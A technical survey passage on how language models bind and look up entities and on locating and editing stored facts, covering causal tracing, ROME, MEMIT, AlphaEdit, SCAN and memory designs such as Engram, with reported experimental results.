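A story with two drinks can't show how precise a pointer is, because there is only one wrong drink. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that position often isn't enough to find the answer. They distinguish three mechanisms. The positional mechanism fetches the answer from the group at a given place in the list, such as the second. The lexical mechanism fetches it from the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

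They designed pairs of texts in which each mechanism gives a different answer. The base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the source text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers swap the vector at the last token from the source into the base, just before the model retrieves its answer:

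| What the swapped vector refers to | Answer in the base text |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | jam |
| The group that contains Ann (lexical) | ale |
| The word "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | tea |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer itself, because attention only reads backwards. For "What does Ann love?", the token "pie" can hold Ann's name as an address because it comes after "Ann" in the source text. For "Who loves pie?", the answer is "Ann", and that token can't hold anything about "pie", which comes later. The model first has to get a pointer to "Ann" from the token "pie" and then follow it back.

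In the table, the reflexive answer is also the correct answer to the source text, so the swap might have just copied the word. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base text. The model did not answer "cod" after a swap at the same layer, but it did after a swap one layer later. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer that the model could follow only if the word was in the text.

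The clearest results come from gemma-2-2b-it, a model with two billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. The positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated position. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the answer was the last word in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a consistent pattern across nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, running two tasks on all nine and all ten of their tasks on two of them.

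They then combined the mechanisms in a formula. If the swapped vector points to group P by position, group L by word and group R by direct pointer, the score for group i is

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = L] + w_ref · [i = R]

N is a bell curve centred on P, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights depend on the group they point to. The curve's width, σ, depends on P and is greatest towards the middle of the list. If σ is half a group, the group next to P gets 14% as much from the curve as P does. If σ is two groups, that neighbour gets 88% as much, so position hardly distinguishes it from P.

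Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it's answers on one task and tested it on separate examples. Its predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Their claim of 95% agreement refers to this similarity, not to the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. Giving every group the same probability scores about 0.5 on this scale. Placing all the probability on the group indicated by position scores 0.44, because it rules out the neighbouring groups that the model often chooses. Replacing the bell curve in the full formula with an exact position lowered similarity to 0.85.

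This makes the model's addressing different from a computer's. A register machine can read cell 10 as easily as cell 1, and it never returns the contents of cell 9 instead. The language model's positional address is precise at the ends of a list but imprecise in the middle, where other addresses, which refer to words instead of positions, compensate. All of these addresses normally lead to the same group, so you can't tell from a correct answer how many the model used. But changing only one of them may leave the others pointing to the old item.

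Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer texts by inserting filler sentences that mentioned no people or objects between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms changed little until the text was about ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal spread out further. At 10,000 tokens of filler, position carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

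### Splitting a match into its parts

An attention head adds up all the evidence for a match in one number, the dot product of query and key. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to separate the contributions. To isolate order, for example, they take queries and keys that refer to the same place in a list and average their outer products. They do the same for queries and keys that refer to different places, and subtract:

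ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the places match − average of q kᵀ when they don't

Everything that is the same in both cases cancels out, and a standard decomposition of the remaining matrix gives the query and key directions the head uses to compare places. A similar calculation isolates the identity of the word in the question.

Lee and colleagues applied this to prompts with nine objects in nine boxes. In the relevant heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, order usually took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping either part alone between the keys of the correct box and a wrong one moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. This supports the concern about partial edits, since the unchanged part kept some of the attention on the correct box.

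The method can also reveal errors that aren't visible in the final attention pattern. In one example, the order part of a head's score favoured one wrong box and the word part favoured another. The two features explained only part of the score, and researchers can use the method to find only features they already know to look for.

Real texts also tend to state several facts about each person, so one index per person isn't enough. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. In a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a handful of directions were enough to decode which person each city was linked to and by which relation. The cities formed a grid along the two main directions, with people along one side and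 relations along the other.

The query was of the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to take the relation from the example and the person from the question. Dai and colleagues moved the vector of a city such as Berlin to different points on the grid and recorded the model's score for it as the answer. The score was highest in the city's own cell and fell gradually towards the edges. When they shifted the relation index in the example by one, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. Similar changes along random directions had little effect. They found the same structure in Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025. The grid resembles a table in a computer's memory, with a row and a column for each entry, but the boundaries between its cells are gradual.

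### When the text changes a binding

Language models seem to update a variable by leaving the old entry in place and adjusting the lookup, whereas a computer overwrites the variable's cell. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models a text in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Later in the text, R and S swap contents, and the model has to answer what R contains. The model could rewrite both entries when it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original entries, change R's binding ID to S's when the question comes, and fetch the sock from its original place in the text.

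The evidence favours the second possibility. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went from its first mention to the end of the prompt without passing through an updated entry for Box R. Replacing the activations just after the swap sentence affected only the answer about one box. Replacing them at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect, whichever box the question named. With only 38 of its 672 attention heads active, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

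Oh and Demberg also tested whether the heads that follow the pointer do so by matching binding IDs in queries and keys. They shifted the ID in the query, in the keys or in both. If the head matches them, shifting either should redirect its attention to the other binding ID, and shifting both should restore the match. The table gives the share of prompts in which the head's main focus switched to the other ID:

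| Where they shifted the ID | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 47% | 6% |
| Keys | 31% | 36% |
| Query and keys | 12% | 27% |
| Random direction | 6% | 12% |

Gemma-2-9B behaves as predicted. In the Llama model, changing the query had no effect beyond chance, and the effects of changing both sides didn't cancel out. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models carry the binding information mainly in the keys. But the method treats an ID as a fixed direction, so it could miss an ID that the query encodes in another way. The effects were also much weaker in the newer Gemma-3-12B, so the contrast between the two families depends largely on results from one model. Even so, a pointer edit that works in one model may fail in another.

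Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied longer sequences of changes, in which objects are put into, removed from or moved between seven boxes. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question reached nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%), while probes for the location of every object mentioned stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). Like the small network that Wu and colleagues trained, the model doesn't seem to keep a complete table up to date. Instead, it seems to gather the information it needs after the question names a box.

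When a new object is put into a box, the model binds it much like the original objects, passing on its place in the text through the same subspaces. The model handles removal more crudely. Tang and colleagues found that it marks the removed object itself, not the object's pairing with a box, which makes the object a less likely answer for every box. Probes could also read a more specific mark from the token for the box's number, but erasing that mark didn't restore the object as an answer. Marking only the object doesn't hurt accuracy in the standard test, because each object occurs in only one box.

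Tang and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object:

| What the text describes | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Removing a pill from Box 0, when Box 3 also contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Removing a peach from one box, then putting it into another | 62% | 1% |

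These are failures of isolation, since a change to one box affects the model's answer about another. Llama-3.1-70B made fewer mistakes in every case, and both models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well avoid them. Erasing the removal mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of failures of the first two kinds. For the third kind, it worked in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and half of Llama-3.1-70B's, probably because the model must also account for the order in which the peach left one box and entered the other.

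## Finding and overwriting facts held in the weights

Changing a model's activations affects only a single run, so permanently changing its answer to a question, such as who runs a company, requires changing its weights. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is expensive, so researchers have tried to find the weights that hold the fact and change only those, an approach called locate-then-edit. Its early successes suggested that facts are stored at specific locations in the weights, but later experiments have made this much less certain.

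### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is an interchange intervention in which one input is a damaged copy of the other. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researchers record its activations and the probability it gives to "Seattle".
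2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back the clean vector at one position and layer, then let the remaining layers finish.

The tracing effect measures how much of the answer the restored vector brings back:

effect = p(Seattle | noise, restored vector) − p(Seattle | noise)

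In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a vector raised the probability to 50%, the effect would be 49.9 percentage points. Researchers repeat the restoration for every position and layer, usually restoring several neighbouring layers together.

Among the feed-forward layers, the early and middle ones had the largest average effects, at the last token of the subject (the end of "Needle"). *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports a similar tendency in a two-layer toy model, where the first feed-forward layer mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that the early and middle layers store facts about the subject. But causal tracing restores activations, so it shows where information about a fact passes through the network, not whether the weights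 there hold the fact. Meng and colleagues tested that further inference by editing those weights.

### ROME and MEMIT

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory. Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The key is the activity of the layer's hidden units at the last token of "The Space Needle". The value is an output vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token, and the editor searches for it by gradient descent. A rank-one update to the matrix then links the key to the value. In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and six billion parameters, ROME normally edits layer 6, because tracing effects were high on average around that layer.

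Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing such edits. An edit should change the answer to the original prompt (efficacy) and to rewordings of it (generalisation), but not answers about similar subjects (specificity). For instance, an edit that makes the model place Paris in another country should not change its answer that Marseille is in France.

A second method, MEMIT, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. According to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), it can edit up to 10,000 facts. The keys of the facts already in the matrix are not all known, so MEMIT estimates their average outer product from a sample of ordinary text (*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, 2026).

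*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, noted that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, because they have different subjects and therefore different keys. A database could store the fact once and look it up by either the person or the company.

### Writing where the fact is not stored

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured each fact's tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to write a false answer at the same layers. Their measure of success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

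rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Yet tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT usually write, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a strong tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

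Almost every edit to a layer other than the last succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to predict, but Hase and colleagues found much the same result when success varied more. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and editing by ordinary training instead of ROME. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

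An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads the model to add 20 to the score of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged. Hase and colleagues propose a hypothesis along these lines: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they find it surprising in one respect, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

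The best place to write a fact also depends on the method. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, taught new facts to Llama-3.1-8B by training small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, in different parts of the network. With adapters in every layer, the model answered 89.6% of direct and reworded questions correctly. With adapters only in a group of late layers, it answered 52.1% correctly, compared with 32.4% for an equally large group of early layers. In all five models tested, late layers also did better than early ones on questions that required the model to generalise. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, usually edit early or middle layers. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that such results show where an intervention works and don't establish that facts occupy separate modules.

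Weights therefore meet the first test of addressability for new facts, but not clearly for old ones. Someone editing a model chooses where to write a new fact, and so knows where it is. But neither tracing nor a successful edit shows where the fact learned in training was stored.

### What happens to the old fact

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for the old facts by setting some weights in the edited matrix to zero. A mask, which is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the matrix, determined which weights to remove. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. The training favored masks that made the model more likely to give the old answer than the new one, removed no more than about 10% of the weights, and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

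They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that had played no part in its training. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on one of the edited layers, and tested it on 1,000 different edits:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same top answer as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
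| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

An edit counts as "reversed" if the old answer is again more probable than the new one. Without the mask, this was true of at most 7.2% of edits. The ROME masks also reversed edits to ten kinds of relation absent from their training, 77% of them in GPT-2 XL and 59% in the Llama model. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

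Holmov and colleagues attribute these results to the strength of the signal an edit writes. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score rose from 0.13 to 4.55, 35 times the normal level. Later attention layers contributed far more than usual to the new answer, while later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention contribution. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT don't overwrite a fact but suppress it by taking over attention.

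There is strong evidence that the old facts survive. A mask trained on other facts can't contain the information that Marie Curie discovered radium, so if the model gives that answer again once the mask is applied, it must have kept the information somewhere. Holmov and colleagues also reversed more than 90% of edits without training a mask, by setting the 30% of weights that an edit had changed most to zero. An edit adds a correction to one matrix, or a few, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the old fact may be in other layers, or it may still be in the edited matrix along with the correction.

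The trained mask also shows that the same positions matter for very different facts. The average change at the positions it removed in GPT-2 XL was only a tenth of the average across the matrix, so the mask doesn't simply undo the largest changes. But ROME calculates every update using the same statistics about typical keys, which may be one reason the edits have so much in common.

The role of attention is less certain. ROME writes at the last token of the subject, the answer appears at the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry information from one position to the other. Attention would therefore contribute strongly to the new answer whether the edit had erased the old fact or only outweighed it. This contribution would shrink whenever a mask weakened the edit. Holmov and colleagues measured the attention layers' contribution, but a direct test would change the attention and leave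 the edited weights alone. The pattern was also weaker in the Llama model, where the average probability of an edited answer was only about 0.02%.

Holmov and colleagues describe the masked weights as necessary for editing, but 38% of edits succeeded without them. Their models had at most seven billion parameters, and they did not study newer editing methods. Still, a fact removed by editing may come back. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which edited models returned to the original fact when given adversarial prompts.

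### Whether the consequences follow

An edit that moves the capital of France from Paris to Lyon passes the rereading test only if it also changes every answer that depends on the capital. Edited language models usually fail this test. Holmov and colleagues cite four studies from 2023 and 2024 in which edits failed to spread to related facts or distorted them.

They attribute this failure to the old fact, which survives the edit and which other questions can still retrieve. That is plausible, but they did not test whether edits spread better when the old fact is gone. Another possible explanation is that the weights act as an associative memory, in which an edit links one key to one value. A question that reaches the same fact through another subject produces a different key. If so, the second sentence about Tim Cook would need its own edit even if the first edit had completely erased the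 old association.

How an editor writes a fact into the weights makes a large difference. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained invented facts into Qwen3 models, mostly by training LoRA adapters and merging them into the weights. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model that has only memorised this sentence can answer when Zorvathine melts, but may not be able to use the fact to work out that liquid nitrogen would melt a Zorvathine vessel.

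O'Neill and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. Strict scoring required the right conclusion, while lenient scoring also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question. When they trained a model on the same statement in two fixed formats, its lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than its strict score, so it often recited the fact without applying it. Training on 24 varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points.

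Some of those examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which could have given the model an advantage. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also trained a model on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. The gap still shrank, from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Repeating the single statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve performance on questions that required the model to use the fact. Varied wording may help by linking the fact to many cues, so that a new question is more likely to retrieve it.

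Edited facts therefore pass the rereading test only in part. Later computation uses an edited fact when a question resembles the prompt used to make the edit, and varied training widens the range of questions that work. But the model doesn't read the fact from a single stored copy for every purpose, so an edit may not change everything that depends on the fact.

### Effects on other facts

Even a single edit can change answers it should leave alone. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ROME changes the citizenship of the footballer Marco Reus to British. The model then also gives answers connected with Britain to unrelated questions about Reus, such as who he is married to. ROME writes at the last token of the name, which the model processes before the rest of a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of". Every prompt that begins with the name therefore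 produces much the same key, whichever fact it concerns.

The same paper proposes writing the edit later, at the last token of the relation ("of" in this prompt) and in middle-to-late layers. This improved the protection of other facts about the subject by more than 30%. On its own, though, it made the edit spill over to other people with the same relation, because their facts now shared a key. The method therefore needs an extra term that keeps the keys of different people apart.

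*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that ROME and MEMIT both disturbed neighbouring facts more as sequential edits accumulated. Models edited with ROME also forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as those edited with MEMIT.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to prevent this. It collects keys for a sample of knowledge that should stay the same, finds directions that have almost no overlap with any of them, and restricts every update to those directions. This protects the sampled keys just as the correction along (1, −0.75) protected y from a change to x. The protection covers only the sampled keys, and the method requires the matrix to have unused directions left.

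Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, which they define as the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16% | 100% | 48% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B | 8% | 99% | 49% | 69% |
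| GPT2-XL | 22% | 100% | 49% | 48% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11% | 97% | 48% | 48% |

This measure compares only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. By 5,000 edits, all four models had fallen to about that level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may have run out, but they can't say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

Even within the original range, specificity dropped after 2,000 edits, from 89% to 69% in Llama3-8B and from 83% to 76% in GPT-J, so many neighbouring facts were not protected. The edited models also generated incoherent text, although Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a fault in the published code. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the method's assumption that an edit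 passes into the stream unchanged.

Some of this deterioration is avoidable. Solving for all edits together works much better than making them one by one, but corrections rarely arrive together. Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived a step-by-step update that produces the same matrix as solving for every edit at once. With some rearrangement, the update for a new key k and value v is

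W_new = W + λ₁ (v − Wk) kᵀ A⁻¹

Here A is a running sum of the outer products of keys with themselves, covering the original keys, weighted by λ₂, and the keys of all edits so far, weighted by λ₁. The formula resembles the delta rule, but multiplying by A⁻¹ shrinks the correction along directions that stored keys already use heavily. The standard form of MEMIT leaves earlier edits out of A, so a new write can damage them. In the worst case, its changes to the weights grow in proportion to the number of edits. The changes grow at most logarithmically for methods that include earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, and stay below a fixed limit for the new update. The match with solving everything at once is exact only if the editor takes all keys and values from the original model and treats each layer separately.

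The results are the strongest argument for editing ordinary weights, because they show that collapse is not inevitable when facts share weights. Liu and colleagues used this update to make 10,000 separate edits to Qwen3-8B. The new answer was the model's top prediction 98.8% of the time after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%.

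The edited model still did poorly on reworded prompts and unrelated questions in CounterFact. It gave the new answer to 54% of reworded prompts after 1,000 edits and 49% after 10,000, and its scores for leaving unrelated answers unchanged were 11% and 9%. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions, the corresponding scores after 10,000 edits were much higher, at 85% and 37%. Low scores on unrelated questions may partly reflect the benchmarks, since the unedited Llama3-8B scored only 32% on this part of ZsRE in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

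Ordinary training can cause forgetting much sooner. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another, and then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they trained every fact as a repeated statement, and 46% when they used varied examples. The amount of forgetting depended on how they trained the later facts. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the later ones were repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they were varied examples. How they trained the first fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements also changed the weights more, which may account for part of the effect.

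As with ROME and MEMIT, a fact could remain in the weights after the model stopped answering questions about it correctly. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. Writing the fact had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of that gain remained. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact written later. The cues for older facts seem to have become linked to newer ones, though a probable sentence doesn't prove that the old answer can still be retrieved. Training each adapter to use different input directions from the earlier ones hardly helped. Accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7%, compared with 44.4% without this constraint.

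Ordinary weights do reasonably well on the isolation test when there are few edits and the facts concern unrelated subjects, but badly when the facts concern the same subject. With thousands of edits, the result depends on whether the editor keeps track of every earlier write, which a register machine never has to do.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to passing, but it doesn't write to the original weights. It uses transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a model's feed-forward layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For each edit, SCAN finds the features that contributed to the old answer, changes what they output, and saves the changed features as a separate entry. If a later prompt activates a similar enough set of features, SCAN adds the resulting difference in their output to the model's residual stream. Otherwise,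 the model runs as usual.

After 1,000 successive edits on CounterFact, SCAN produced the new answer for 100% of the original prompts in Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B. It also succeeded on 87% to 98% of rewordings and preserved 92% to 95% of unrelated answers. AlphaEdit succeeded on only 18% to 40% of the rewordings in the same tests. The models' general abilities held up through 3,000 SCAN edits. These results depend heavily on how SCAN decides that a prompt matches an entry. GRACE, an older method that also keeps edits outside the weights, preserved almost every unrelated answer in these tests but succeeded on no more than 1% of the rewordings, because its entries matched little beyond the exact prompt.

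## Networks built or trained to keep knowledge at known sites

SCAN and GRACE attach a store to a model that learned without one. Researchers can also set up known storage sites during training, so that the model learns to use them. Some give the network a memory with its own addresses. Others leave knowledge in ordinary weights and analyse or constrain those weights to tie a piece of knowledge to a small, known set of them.

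### Memory layers and Engram

The Neural Turing Machine and the differentiable neural computer each couple a network to a separate addressable memory. Later designs use added memory mainly to store what the network learns in training. One such design, the memory layer, replaces a feed-forward layer. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) explains that it works much like attention, except that its keys and values are trained weights. A memory layer can have millions of these keys and values, so it uses only the k entries whose keys best match the query.

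Scoring millions of keys for every token would be too slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two halves. With 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves, the layer has a million keys. A key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the layer scores only the 2,000 halves, keeps the k best first halves and the k best second halves, and picks the k best keys from their combinations. This finds the same keys as a full search. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer without one and ran twice as fast.

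Each entry in a memory layer has its own row, but training determines what goes into it, and an editor has to run the model to see which rows a prompt uses. With Engram, a memory from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the editor can calculate the rows from the text alone. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works at each position:

1. The module takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It applies eight hash functions to each group. A hash function turns the tokens into a row number by fixed arithmetic.
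2. Each hash function has its own table. The module fetches one row from every table and joins the rows into a single vector.
3. Two trained matrices turn this vector into a key k and a value v. The module compares the key with the residual stream h to compute a gate between 0 and 1, α = σ(k · h / √d), leaving out a rescaling step.
4. The module multiplies v by the gate, mixes in a little from nearby positions, and adds the result to the residual stream.

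In the phrase "Alexander the Great", the gate opens at "Great", where the last three tokens identify the person. The gate can close if the fetched content doesn't fit the context.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Both had 26.7 billion parameters and were trained on the same text with the same computation per token. One model replaced some of its feed-forward networks with Engram, a lookup-table memory with 5.7 billion parameters. It scored 60.4% on MMLU and 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the other model scored 57.4% and 50.9%. Smaller models did best when the memory held 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. Above that share, losing feed-forward networks hurt more than the extra memory helped, because a lookup table can't replace computation that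 depends on context.

Switching off the Engram memory in the trained model reduced its scores on factual questions to between 29% and 44% of their original level. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, the model kept 81% to 93% of its original scores. The model had never trained without the memory, so switching it off may have disrupted more than factual recall, but the contrast suggests that Engram holds much of the model's factual knowledge.

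According to *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek has since used Engram in its model V4.1-Flash. They point out that unrelated phrases share a row whenever a hash function gives them the same number. Using several hash functions reduces this interference, because two phrases rarely collide in all of them. They also object that one gate controls the whole fetched vector, so the module can't select the financial part of what it stores for "the bank" and leave out the part about rivers. Their design stores each phrase as a list of coefficients on a shared set of vectors and gives each vector its own gate. In a small model, this raised accuracy from 37.6% to 79.1% on one test of finding a fact in a long text. An editor could still change one phrase's coefficients, but changing a shared vector would affect every phrase that uses it.

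The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes Engram as explicit memory, meaning a separate component with its own addressing and retrieval operations. It also classes Engram as offline, because Engram's content normally stays fixed after training. An addressable table therefore only provides a place to write new entries, and experiments would have to test whether the rest of the network uses them.

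### An edit that has to carry through a second step

Niu tested this in small networks trained on an artificial world with 2,000 entities and about 40,000 facts. In an invented example, Ann works for Birch, a company based in Cairo, and another company, Maple, is based in Lima. A one-step question asks for Ann's employer, and a two-step question asks for the city where her employer is based. An edit that changes Ann's employer to Maple propagates if the answer to the two-step question changes from Cairo to Lima.

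The experiment compared four kinds of network, with five training runs of each. Two kinds had 12 different layers, and two had three layers applied four times in a loop. One kind in each pair also had a shared memory, which it read three times in each forward pass. The memory consisted of 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chose two of them for each read.

The plain 12-layer network never learned to answer two-step questions that combined facts in ways absent from its training. The other three kinds did, at least well enough to pass 10% accuracy (chance was about 0.4%). A memory did not help if the network could read it only once, but two reads were enough. Niu concludes that learning to combine facts requires repeated access to the same stored material, through either a loop or a memory.

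Editing divided the networks differently. In the networks with memory, Niu found the expert that dominated the retrieval of a fact and changed one of its 320 value rows. In the others, the edit changed a few columns of a feed-forward output matrix, much as ROME does. The table shows the share of two-step answers that changed to the correct new answer, from the lowest to the highest of the five runs. It covers only questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that changed the one-step answer:

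| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Three layers in a loop | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

Leaving out failed edits favours the networks with memory, because every edit to the other networks took effect. In the worst run with memory, only 157 of 232 edits took effect. Counting the failures would lower that run's score from 0.71 to about 0.48, still well above the score of the best run without memory.

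Niu traced the difference to rereading. In the looped network with memory, the same expert supplied each tested fact both for a one-step question and as the second step of a longer question. Suppressing that expert throughout the run cut one-step accuracy to 17% on average, while suppressing a different expert had almost no effect.

The plain network is the less informative comparison because it could not combine facts in new ways, so it had probably memorised the answers to the two-step questions it got right. If it stored "the city of Ann's employer" as a separate fact, changing Ann's employer would not change that answer. The loop without memory is a fairer comparison because it had learned to combine facts. But Niu did not search it for storage sites as thoroughly as the memory, so a better edit might exist. Its top score of 0.30 also comes from a single run, and the other four runs scored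 between 0.04 and 0.11.

Switching off the memory reduced one-step accuracy from 99.8% to 33%, so the remaining layers had kept some facts. Disabling the router, which has about 0.15% as many weights as the experts, left every expert intact but reduced accuracy to 1%. Combining facts was more fragile than recalling them. After Niu deleted half of the experts' weights, the network still answered 79% of one-step questions, but its accuracy on new two-step questions fell from 81% to 2%.

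### Side effects in Niu's memory

About 310 facts share each of the 128 experts. An edit to one row changed about 1.5% of unrelated facts, but between 6% and 30% of the facts in the same expert, depending on the run. The risk grew with the similarity between the network's internal vectors for the two facts, measured by their cosine, which is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors in the same direction:

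| Similarity to the edited fact | Facts in the same expert that changed |
|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

Editing all 320 rows instead of one barely improved propagation, which was already near its ceiling, but changed 78% to 92% of the facts in the same expert. This interference also occurs in a single weight matrix when its keys overlap. An expert is a small associative memory, and routing protects a fact only from edits to facts in other experts.

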